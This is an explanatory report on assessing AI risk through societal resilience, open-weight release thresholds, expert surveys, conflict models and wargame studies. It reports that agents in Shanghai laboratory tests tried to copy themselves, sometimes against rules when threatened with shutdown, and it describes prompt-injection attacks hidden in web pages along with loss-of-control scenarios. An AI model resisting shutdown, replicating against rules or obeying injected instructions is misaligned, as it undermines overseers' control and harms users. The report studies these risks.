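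The groups overlap. Hospital beds count towards vulnerability and stockpiled medicines towards coping capacity, though a patient in an epidemic may need both in the same week. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if a society made no meaningful response. That definition would have separated the groups more cleanly, but they decided it would be too hard to measure.

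The framework also counts the presence of terrorist groups and the availability of weapons materials as vulnerabilities. These factors mostly affect whether someone attempts an attack, so they belong to P rather than H. An assessor who has already estimated the number of attackers in a scenario model should leave these factors out here to avoid counting them twice.

### The Australian trial

Gandhi and colleagues tried out the framework on Australia, using public data on cyber risks and on chemical and biological risks. Some of their figures are:

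| | Cyber risks | Chemical and biological risks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 30.5% of businesses with ten or more employees had a cyber incident, compared with an average of 19.5% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 4.6 |
| Coping capacity | 1.8 million software developers on GitHub, the 19th most in the world | Two of six surveyed hospitals in Queensland had trained for such attacks in the past year |
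| Adaptive capacity | 15% of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024 | No requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA |

The researchers did not try to combine these figures into an overall score because the exercise was exploratory. They also had no baseline for judging the results, since they had not defined how much resilience would be enough or collected the same data for other countries.

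Some of the evidence also seems contradictory. Australia has few hospital beds for a rich country, yet the Global Health Security Index ranked its health-care capacity fifth in the world. A United Nations agency put Australia in the top tier of its cybersecurity index in the same year that only 15% of government bodies met the required practices. The two cyber results are compatible, because a country can have good laws and agencies while most of its ministries neglect the security of their own computers. But averaging them would hide that neglect, which is the problem that most needs attention.

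A country can also rank high despite a low score. Australia came second in the world for its oversight of potentially dangerous research, but it scored only 50%.

Many of the data were old or indirect. The health index was from 2021, and Gandhi and colleagues found no cybersecurity index with equally useful detail. They used the number of GitHub developers as a stand-in for the number of security professionals, but most people who write software don't defend networks. One entry in their table is a B-minus that Anthropic's Claude gave Australia's plan for chemical and biological incidents.

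Even with good data, researchers wouldn't know whether the indicators predict how well a country copes. The 2019 edition of the same health index ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second among 195 countries, and both then had high death rates from COVID-19. This shows that a country can have laboratories and plans and still fail to use them well. It doesn't prove that the index is useless, because it is only one pandemic and well-prepared countries may count more of their deaths. An AI version of the index would be even harder to check, because no country has yet been through a large AI-enabled attack.

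The trial still helped Gandhi and colleagues identify possible improvements in medical stockpiles, DNA screening, emergency training, government security practices, and the cyber workforce. Australia can act on these without knowing its overall score.

### The same capability on either side of a threshold

An AI developer could use such information to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, have developed a framework that takes some account of a model's surroundings. Its original version analyses three aspects of a risk:

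- The deployment environment is where and under what constraints people use the model, including its oversight and the infrastructure it depends on.
- The threat source is whoever or whatever could trigger the harm, such as a criminal, a misaligned model or a careless operator.
- The enabling capability is the ability that makes the harm possible.

The companion *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) adds societal resilience and adapts the approach to models whose parameters anyone can download. Concordia AI wrote it with Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases such models. Its examples of resilience include teaching people to recognise misinformation, strengthening cybersecurity and requiring checks on DNA orders.

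Tse and colleagues use the first three aspects to judge how much risk a release creates, and resilience to judge how much risk a society can safely absorb. A release crosses a threshold when its risk exceeds that amount, so the same model can cross the threshold in one society but not in another.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an open-weight model would help criminals cause an extra $3 billion of damage a year in each of two countries. One has enough response teams, spare equipment and insurance to absorb $5 billion a year before essential services begin to fail. The other can absorb only $1 billion. The model is below the threshold in the first country and above it in the second, although a capability test would give the same result in both. Tse and colleagues don't use figures like these or provide a scale for resilience. They recommend judging all four aspects together.

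They also argue that developers should set lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for models they host themselves. A developer should assess what a well-resourced group could get from the model by training it further, because a single skilled team can remove the safeguards and republish the result for everyone else. But defenders can also run and adapt an open-weight model on their own systems, so a release can increase resilience. Whether a release reduces risk overall depends on whether defenders adapt faster than attackers.

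The assessment places a model in one of three zones:

- In the green zone, the developer can release the weights in full, with documentation and some monitoring. The remaining risk must be broadly acceptable even if someone trains the model for malicious purposes.
- In the yellow zone, the developer restricts the release or carries it out in stages. It might give access only to vetted researchers, or host the model itself while it decides whether to publish the weights.
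- In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a model turns out to belong in this zone after its weights are public, other organisations have to limit the damage.

Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in August 2026. It first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations.

The threshold rule is difficult to apply because it's unclear whose resilience counts. Tse and colleagues refer to the "receiving society", but people everywhere can download an open-weight model. A release that is acceptable for the first country in the example therefore also reaches criminals who target the second. If a developer used the least resilient country as its standard, it might never release a capable model. If it used a world average, people in the least resilient countries would bear a risk that their countries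 can't absorb. The framework doesn't settle this question, and resilience isn't included in its descriptions of the three zones.

### What the tests in Shanghai varied

In July 2025, the Shanghai laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* assessed 18 models using the original three aspects and placed none of them in the red zone. All were in the green zone for cyberattacks and for uncontrolled AI research, while most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out the yellow zone for most models.

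The researchers described the deployment environment in some detail. For cyberattacks, they imagined criminals hiding behind anonymous servers, a network of more than 50 hijacked machines, and a state that attacks from shielded safe houses with a private collection of unknown software flaws. But in the hacking challenges, each model worked in an isolated software container with standard security tools and internet access. The descriptions of all three imagined environments cover the attacker's resources but not the victim's defences or the country that would have to recover.

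Besides building the simulated fraud ring, the researchers did vary the models' surroundings in their test of agents that could copy themselves. Limits on computing resources made some models copy themselves less, while a threat of shutdown could make them try again even when the rules forbade it.

The February 2026 update covers 13 newer models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that the laboratory expanded its test of autonomous hacking to 32 environments, 17 of them new. The laboratory also let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite the files containing their basic instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tried 30 attacks on them that hid malicious instructions in web pages.

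| Model | Successful attacks with the original file | Successful attacks with the rewritten file |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

The agents may have become more cautious because Moltbook users were discussing security so much. Of the 100 most popular posts, 34 were about safety awareness. This suggests that an agent's social surroundings can affect its behaviour, but the evidence is weak, because for two of the models the difference was a single attack. An agent that spent 48 hours among scammers might have learned something quite different.

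These experiments varied computers, networks and instructions, but none compared the harm from the same attack in different societies, such as a country with good hospitals and one without. This gap matters more for a yellow rating on persuasion than for a green rating based on a model's inability to carry out an attack, because that inability applies in every country. A model that shifts opinions in conversation could do much more damage just before an election in a country with no trusted news source than in one with several. The zones are therefore better for deciding which models need closer study than for judging how dangerous a model would be in a particular place.

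### How much experts expect policy to help

When researchers can't measure the effect of better preparation, they can ask experts to estimate it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous reasons. The 272 participants came from 37 countries and answered between September and November 2025. They rated the severity and likelihood of harms only for risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each risk.

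The researchers defined vulnerability as a combination of exposure, meaning how much a group or sector interacts with AI systems or depends on them, and sensitivity, meaning how badly it would suffer if the harm occurred. Disaster researchers usually treat exposure and vulnerability as separate. Separating them is useful because a single vulnerability rating doesn't show whether a bank depends too heavily on AI and can use less of it, or has fragile finances and needs more capital. The definition also fits some harms badly, since people who never use AI could still catch a disease that someone created with its help.

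The experts rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable groups, and information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. They did not rate countries, so the study can't show whether a given risk is worse for Australia than for Nigeria.

The experts also estimated the probability of catastrophic harm from each of 24 risks by 2030 in two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices but add no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce these risks. The table shows average estimates for some of the most serious risks.

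| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |

The number of risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five, but none fell below 5%. Average severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale. The experts evidently thought that reasonable policies would help a great deal but still leave a lot of risk.

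The study can't show how much of this improvement would come from societal resilience. The researchers kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short to avoid influencing the answers, so one expert may have pictured safer models and another better hospitals, which would need different budgets and laws. Risks with high estimates also had more room to fall, so a large drop doesn't necessarily mean that the experts considered a risk easy to reduce.

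The probabilities may be too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, and those who chose to take part may have been unusually worried. The threshold for a catastrophic financial loss was also fairly low, at $100 billion, which is about 0.1% of a year's world output but nearly 6% of Australia's. Many countries could absorb such a loss together, but a small country that suffered it alone might not recover for decades. A scale that rates both cases as equally catastrophic does not account for this difference in resilience.

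### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a risky way, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Developers and regulators can intervene in the first two stages by changing the model or limiting access to it. Adaptation means intervening in the last three to reduce the expected harm from a capability that has already spread.

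Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to write phishing emails to employees of an arms manufacturer. The company can avoid some attacks by making its employees' names and contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff to recognise the emails and by requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files. If the criminal still steals the files and sells them to a foreign government, false documents that the company planted among the real ones can limit the damage.

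In the terms of the scenario models, avoidance reduces the number of attempts, defence reduces the chance that each one succeeds, and remedy reduces the damage from each success. Suppose a country faces 1,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $200,000. The expected loss is $10 million. If avoidance, defence and remedy each reduce their factor by a fifth, the loss falls to about $5.1 million, so three modest improvements can achieve nearly as much as halving the number of attempts. The benefit will be smaller if the measures overlap, for example if hiding contact details deters only careless criminals whose emails the staff would have recognised anyway.

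The same approach applies to other harms. After AI-generated fakes mislead voters, a country might investigate openly and, in an extreme case, rerun the election. After an attack on its power grid, it might rely on spare equipment, repair plans and compensation. Bernardi and colleagues offer these as ideas and don't claim that any would work well.

They argue for adaptation on the grounds that limits on models become less effective over time. By their account, training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, a rule for every model above a fixed capability would cover more and more small organisations, and eventually perhaps individuals. Limits on models can also block good uses. For example, a model that refuses to discuss viruses is less useful to medical students as well as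 to terrorists.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of a model. They made a related case with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026. The three expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that changes in people and organisations will do more to determine the pace of AI's effects. They call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. The case for resilience doesn't depend on their being right about the pace. If they are right, societies have some time to prepare. If AI causes harm sooner than they expect, preparation becomes more urgent, although some of it will come too late.

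Resilience helps only with harms that a society can recover from. A society can repair a power grid or rerun an election, but it can't recover from a disaster that kills nearly everyone or permanently removes people's control over their institutions. Only measures that prevent such disasters or stop them from spreading can help.

### Weights, averages and borders

Anyone who combines indicators into a single score has to decide how much each one matters. Suppose two countries receive scores out of 100 for low vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity, where higher is better. Country A scores 80, 40 and 60, and Country B scores 50, 70 and 60. With equal weights, both average 60. If low vulnerability counts for half of the total and the other two for a quarter each, A scores higher, by 65 to 57.5. If coping capacity counts for half instead, B scores higher, by 62.5 to 55.

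The right weights for the indicators depend on the harm, because a country needs different strengths against a slow loss of skills than against a sudden epidemic. Researchers would normally estimate such weights from past disasters, but few are relevant. Averaging the indicators also lets a strength offset a fatal weakness. A country with plenty of vaccine but no way to detect an outbreak could get a respectable score and still start vaccinating months too late. Until there is better evidence, assessors should publish the separate indicators and check whether their conclusion holds under different weights.

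National figures can hide weak regions. Suppose a country has ten regions of equal population. Nine have 2.7 hospital beds per 1,000 people and the tenth has 0.7, so the national average is 2.5. If an outbreak in the tenth region requires two beds per 1,000 people there, the national average seems sufficient, but the region is short by 1.3 beds per 1,000 unless ambulances can move patients elsewhere. Gandhi and colleagues note that assessors could apply their framework to regions, cities or sectors. However, local data are often scarcer, as the survey of six Queensland hospitals suggests.

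One country's weakness can also put another at risk. If 19 of 20 countries require companies to screen DNA orders, a determined buyer can order from the twentieth. The 19 countries then get much less protection than their own policies suggest, and a disease made with that DNA could reach all of them. Shared software can also spread harm across borders. In July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines, police and media, costing the country more than 1 billion Australian dollars. No indicator of Australian policy could have measured the quality of that update, though an indicator of dependence on foreign software might have given some warning.

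A national score is most informative about harms that start and end in the same country. Diseases and software failures can spread across borders, so assessors also need to know about the weakest suppliers and the countries where an outbreak could grow unnoticed.

### When resilience becomes an excuse

The most worrying use of these methods would be to justify a release the developer already wanted to make. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that a model with some ability to carry out cyberattacks may deserve less priority in a country that is resilient to them. This is reasonable if the resilience is real, but a developer has a commercial interest in believing that it is. A developer could also easily select favorable evidence, such as by citing Australia's place in the top tier of a cybersecurity index and leaving out that only 15% of government bodies met the required practices.

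The people who decide on a release also rarely absorb the harm. In the Delphi study, the experts assigned the most responsibility for reducing risks to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, but considered users and the public most vulnerable. If a hospital has to hire extra staff to cope with more cyberattacks, the cost doesn't appear in the developer's accounts.

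Several developers can also rely on the same resilience. Suppose a country can absorb $10 billion of additional cyber losses a year, and four companies each release a model that adds $3 billion. Each company can show that the country could absorb the harm from its own model, but the four models together add $12 billion. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases in risk can add up, and recommend that developers periodically review whether the threshold should change. But a developer can't do this well unless it knows what the others plan to release, and a government is better placed to track the total.

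A country still needs resilience, because models can leak, safeguards can fail, and some developers will release models without safeguards. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of policy recommendations from June, proposes that governments require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks and disclose the results, and that governments also invest in making biological attacks and cyberattacks harder to carry out. This spending should not replace the testing and disclosure requirements, particularly as taxpayers would fund much of the investment.

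A sensible rule is to count only defences that someone has tested, such as a backup from which a hospital has restored its data. A planned vaccine factory should not count until it produces vaccine. Developers should also be quicker to add safeguards when evidence suggests a society is weak than to remove them when evidence suggests it is strong, because overestimating resilience can lead to deaths, while underestimating it usually means a delay or a less useful product.

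This rule can hurt poorer countries. If developers restrict their models wherever hospitals and police are weak, they may withhold useful tools from the people with the fewest alternatives, such as staff at a rural clinic without a doctor. A developer that hosts its model can reduce this harm by restricting only dangerous requests, so that the staff can still ask about a child's fever. A developer can't restrict requests to an open-weight model in this way, so the better remedy is to help pay for the missing defences. Disease surveillance in a poor country would also protect its neighbours, and it would be useful in a natural epidemic even if nobody misused the model.

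## War, weak institutions and competition as risk conditions

Governments collect most indicators of resilience in peacetime, and war can make them outdated within weeks. Hospitals fill up, engineers join the army, and officials who checked an AI system's decisions have more urgent work. War also changes who wants to cause harm and what tools they can get. Conflict-risk models are meant to estimate how P and H in R(M, E) shift under such conditions. They need conflict statistics, histories of past crises and a lot of judgement, because there are few records of wars fought with highly capable AI.

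Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, study every kind of war except those between great powers such as the United States and China. Their category includes civil wars, cartel violence, a great power's invasion of a smaller country, and proxy wars, in which outside powers back opposing sides. They ask whether these conflicts could contribute at least a tenth as much to catastrophic risk as great-power war does. They examine three ways this could happen: a smaller conflict could lead to a great-power war, help terrorists carry out a catastrophic attack, or make people lose control of AI systems.

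### Two models of escalation

Model A follows a single conflict as it draws in the great powers:

**risk of great-power war = conflict rate × involvement rate × escalation rate × (1 − de-escalation rate)**

| Factor | Meaning | How AI could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict rate | How often conflicts occur that could plausibly attract great powers | Up, if AI makes armed groups more dangerous |
| Involvement rate | The chance that great powers take part on opposing sides, for example by sending weapons or advisers | Up, if AI makes involvement cheaper and easier to deny |
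| Escalation rate | The chance that this involvement leads to a direct confrontation | Up, if autonomous weapons hit the wrong target or leaders have less time to think |
| De-escalation rate | The chance that diplomacy or restraint stops the escalation | Down, if fake videos undermine trust, or up, if AI improves early warning |

Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 such conflicts occur in a decade, great powers take opposing sides in 30% of them, 5% of those escalate, and diplomacy stops 80% of the escalations. The result is 0.06 great-power wars per decade. If AI raises involvement to 35% and escalation to 7%, and lowers de-escalation to 70%, the result is about 0.15. Three modest changes have multiplied the risk by two and a half. The fall in de-escalation matters most, because it increases the share of escalations that nobody stops from 20% to 30%. (Kempkey and colleagues call the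 result a conditional probability, but a formula that starts with a rate gives an expected number of wars.)

Model B covers conflicts that damage relations between great powers without drawing them into the fighting:

**risk of great-power war = instability effect × baseline crisis rate × crisis escalation rate**

The baseline crisis rate is how often great powers would have dangerous confrontations if smaller conflicts had no effect on them. The crisis escalation rate is the chance that such a confrontation becomes an armed conflict. The instability effect is a multiplier. A value of 1 means smaller conflicts make no difference, and 1.5 means they raise the risk by half.

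AI could increase the instability effect by making propaganda cheaper and harder to trace. Wars also let armies test AI in combat, which may push rivals to buy similar weapons. In Ukraine, for example, a system called Avengers scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Kempkey and colleagues consider it close to certain that such wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. They are much less sure that this makes great-power war more likely, because cheap drones also help defenders inflict heavy losses on massed armour, and weapons that favour defenders can discourage war.

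Many small conflicts could therefore be a serious problem in Model B even if each has almost no chance of escalating in Model A. An assessor can't simply add the two results, because some causes, such as the spread of AI-equipped drones, appear in both.

### What past conflicts can and can't show

The Cold War included dozens of proxy conflicts, none of which led to direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. If there were 40, the risk of escalation could still have been as high as 7% per conflict, at the 95% confidence level. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the danger was high and that leaders managed it, sometimes barely. They cite the 1,152 moderately serious false alarms that American early-warning systems produced between 1977 and 1984, or nearly three a week.

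The false alarms show that there were many opportunities for a mistake, but not how close any of them came to causing a war. The absence of war could equally mean that crises rarely escalated or that leaders usually de-escalated them. If leaders avoided war because they had hours to decide and trusted their communication channels, AI could remove that protection by making weapons faster and fakes more convincing. Losing it would matter less if proxy wars were never very likely to escalate.

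The factors may also be related. States often use proxies to avoid direct confrontation, so greater involvement could come with a lower escalation rate. Russia fought through proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014, but its tensions with NATO rose sharply only after it invaded openly in 2022.

Kempkey and colleagues cite the 61 conflicts in 2024 that involved at least one state as evidence that the conflict rate is rising. That was the highest number at the time since records began in 1946. *UCDP* (2026), from the Uppsala University programme that collects these data, reports 65 for 2025. Eight of those were between states, up from two in 2023. The exact yearly increase is uncertain. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026) puts the 2025 total six above any earlier year, which implies that the programme has revised the 2024 figure of 61 downwards.

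These counts don't show how many of the conflicts could draw in great powers on opposing sides, and they contain no information about AI. By contrast, violence between non-state groups, such as Mexican drug cartels, fell in 2025, killing about 14,500 people, the fewest since 2013.

### Terrorism and the spread of skills

For terrorism, Kempkey and colleagues use a formula much like SaferAI's:

**expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity**

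The attempt rate is how often non-state groups attempt a catastrophic attack, the success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and severity is the harm from each successful attack. The table gives judgements of how likely each factor is to rise as AI advances.

| Pathway | Attempt rate | Success rate | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters and weapons spread from war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility |
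| AI helps people plan attacks | Likely or probable | Likely or probable | Realistic possibility |
| AI helps groups work together | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility |

Only the war-zone pathway depends mainly on conflict. Someone can download an open-weight model anywhere, but a manual or a chatbot is a poor substitute for months of flying drones while an enemy jams the signal. Fighters who gain this experience in one war can use it elsewhere.

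Kempkey and colleagues report that Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first six months of 2023. These figures show that criminals can adopt a military technology quickly. Ukrainian counterintelligence has investigated reports, published in 2025, that people linked to Latin American cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly attack drones, which suggests one way criminals might acquire further skills. Kempkey and colleagues don't attribute the increase in attacks to training in Ukraine, because the jump to 107 happened before Russia's full-scale invasion and before the Legion existed.

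Neither is evidence that AI capabilities have spread from a battlefield to a terrorist group. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that the known transfers involve human skills and conventional drones. Ukraine reportedly sent the Syrian armed group HTS about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators, but the group had been building its own drones since 2019 and the help seems to have made only a modest difference. Ukrainian units now use software that lets several drones coordinate a strike on a target a person has chosen. If that software reached a terrorist group, it could make attacks more severe as well as more likely to succeed, but nobody has documented such a case.

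Several people who carried out or plotted attacks in 2025 had used AI for planning, though there is little sign that it made the attacks more effective. Their access to chatbots didn't depend on a war, so their cases are of little use for estimating how much conflict adds to the risk.

### Direction without size

The terms in the table come from a scale that British intelligence analysts use. In the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%, "realistic possibility" 40% to just under 50%, "likely or probable" 55% to 75%, and "highly likely" 80% to 90%.

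In their table, Kempkey and colleagues use these terms for the chance that a factor rises at all, regardless of how much. "Highly likely" would be correct whether the success rate of terrorist attacks rose from 10% to 10.1% or from 10% to 30%.

Readers also can't multiply the ratings to get an overall risk. If there is a "realistic possibility" that severity will rise, it is still more likely to stay the same or fall, and a large fall could outweigh a small rise in the success rate. Many of the ratings for great-power war use "somewhat likely", which isn't on the government's scale and so has no defined probability range.

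The ratings are more useful for deciding what to investigate. Kempkey and colleagues identify five conditions that affect several pathways: the quality of information, the time leaders have to decide, how threatened great powers feel, the spread of military capabilities, and the erosion of international norms. A government that made crisis communications harder to fake could reduce the risk in both Model A and Model B, even if it didn't know the total risk in either.

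Kempkey and colleagues started by asking whether the risk from smaller conflicts is within a factor of ten of the risk from great-power war, but they can't answer this because they did not estimate the risk from great-power war. They conclude that people who dismiss smaller conflicts should now have to justify that view. Their pathways are a good reason to do more research, but many plausible pathways can still add up to a small risk.

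### How war could weaken control over AI

Loss of control is the most speculative part of their analysis. They use the term for AI systems that act with substantial autonomy towards goals their operators can't reliably predict, limit or override. A war could make this more likely in three ways:

- **Pressure to deploy.** An army that is losing may put a system into use before anyone has finished testing it.
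- **Wider access.** A government that is short of staff may give AI systems more sensitive data, more power to issue orders, or permission to act without approval.
- **Harder detection.** Reliable information may not get out of a war zone. Even if it does, investigators may be unable to tell whether an AI system, an enemy or a broken radio caused a failure. If they do identify the system, nobody may have the authority or safe access to shut it down.

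Each of these claims has plausible arguments against it. A commander may distrust an unpredictable system because it could fire on friendly troops, and prefer a slower one that works every time. AI could support staff rather than replace them, by helping them keep better records and supervise more decisions. Satellite images and AI tools that search public information could make a war zone easier to monitor than it was 20 years ago.

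The argument about cautious commanders is convincing for weapons, whose failures are immediate and visible, but less so for software that ranks intelligence reports or allocates fuel, where a subtle error might go unnoticed for months. Better monitoring also helps with only part of the problem, since people who spot a malfunctioning system in a satellite image may still have no way to turn it off.

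All three mechanisms also require that the countries and groups at war can get highly capable AI, which could take a long time. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by less than a year, which suggests that these countries and groups will not have to wait long for the models themselves. But an armed group would still need chips, electricity and engineers to run them, and may lack all three.

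Kempkey and colleagues declined to put even rough numbers on these mechanisms because that would create "false precision". This was sensible because uncertainty multiplies along a chain of events, as in probabilistic risk assessment. Researchers could still test individual links, for example by comparing how long an army tests new software before and during a war.

### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

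Simulations also provide evidence about AI in war, and they let researchers repeat a crisis under different conditions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash act as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. They moved simultaneously and picked from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and the opponent wasn't told.

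At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
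| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war in two games, but in both it chose a lesser escalation and the accident rule raised it to that level. Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war in one game.

Deadlines seemed to have a strong effect. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. If deadlines made no difference, a win record at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time, so the record alone is only suggestive. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, and Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline.

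A much larger study suggests that results depend heavily on the test format. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, although models threatened to use them in up to 22% of answers.

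Both studies tested GPT-5.2. Its results differ partly because one study counted games and the other counted single answers. A player with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would do so at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games. That is still far below the 64% in Payne's games, where the model had an opponent who could escalate, a position to defend and sometimes a deadline.

The models in the benchmark also answered inconsistently. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of questions. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' actual policies. The language a model works in may also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points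 out that Payne ran every game in English, and Jensen and colleagues cite a finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

These experiments can't be used to predict what a government would do. Payne's countries were fictional, the games rewarded winning, and no human adviser could object. Neither study had people play the same scenarios for comparison. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The models tested are also now well behind the best available.

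A model could still influence such a decision by drafting the list of options that a president sees. The experiments suggest that a model may seem restrained in a calm test but behave differently under a deadline, so an assessor considering this use should vary the time pressure and repeat each question several times.

### Oversight, suppliers and rivals

Institutions can weaken without a war, for example when a government cuts its budget or loses experienced staff. Suppose a ministry uses an AI agent to decide 2,000 benefit claims a day, and 40 officials each check 50 of the decisions and correct every error they contain. If 30 officials leave, the remaining ten can check only a quarter of the decisions. If the agent wrongly rejects one claim in 1,000, an average of 1.5 families a day will then miss out on money they are owed, although neither the model nor its permissions have changed.

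The agent might still be an improvement. If the remaining officials would wrongly reject one in 100 claims, removing the agent would hurt more families. Kempkey and colleagues note that AI could reduce corruption in fragile states. An assessor therefore has to compare the agent with what the weakened institution would do without it, rather than with a well-run ministry in another country.

If every ministry relies on the same company's model, a price rise, a bankruptcy or a disagreement over acceptable uses can disrupt all of them. The government may also accept a model it considers unsafe because it can't switch quickly. If it does switch, its previous risk assessment no longer applies, and staff have to learn the new model's weaknesses while they depend on it. The pressure to skip a new assessment would be greatest during a war.

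Commercial rivalry can lead companies to remove safeguards that all of them would prefer to keep. Suppose two companies compete to sell an army an AI agent that orders supplies. If both require a person to approve large orders, each earns $50 million. Dropping this step makes a company's product faster but costs the company an expected $15 million in accidents. Before accident costs, if only one company drops the step, it earns $80 million and its rival earns $20 million. If both drop it, each earns $50 million. Each company can therefore expect to make more by dropping the step, whatever its rival does, but if both drop it, each can expect to end up with $35 million instead of $50 million.

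Each company then does better without the approval step, whatever its rival does. Dropping the step raises a company's profit from $50 million to $65 million if its rival keeps it, and from $20 million to $35 million if its rival drops it too. So both drop it, and each earns $35 million instead of the $50 million it would have earned if both had kept the step.

The outcome depends on who pays for accidents. If each company expected to pay more than $30 million, it would keep the approval step voluntarily. If the army or civilians bore the whole cost, the companies would have even less reason to keep it. The army could also solve the problem by requiring the step in every bid. An assessor should therefore find out who is liable, what buyers require and how many competitors there are. Some developers' safety rules also depend on what their competitors do, as the next section discusses.

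### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Buyers can also demand fewer restrictions. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

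Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on the court's opinion to recount the dispute. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department in January 2026 that its AI contracts should allow "any lawful use". On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

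Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply chain risk in two courts, because the government had relied on two different laws. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other law. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing authorised functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

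The ruling allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude and to bar contractors from using it in defence work, but it didn't force Anthropic to drop its restrictions. Those restrictions apply only to Claude, so they don't limit what the Pentagon can do with another company's model. If a rival accepts the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic can truthfully report less risk from its own model while the overall risk from military AI stays the same or rises.

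The two sides also disagreed about whether a developer's continuing control over a model makes it safer. Someone worried about misuse would count Anthropic's ability to change Claude as a safeguard. The Pentagon saw it as a weakness, because a supplier could disable something soldiers depend on. Both concerns are reasonable. The dispute may encourage armies to choose open-weight models, which they can run without a developer's cooperation, but the developer could not then monitor the model or correct a dangerous flaw.

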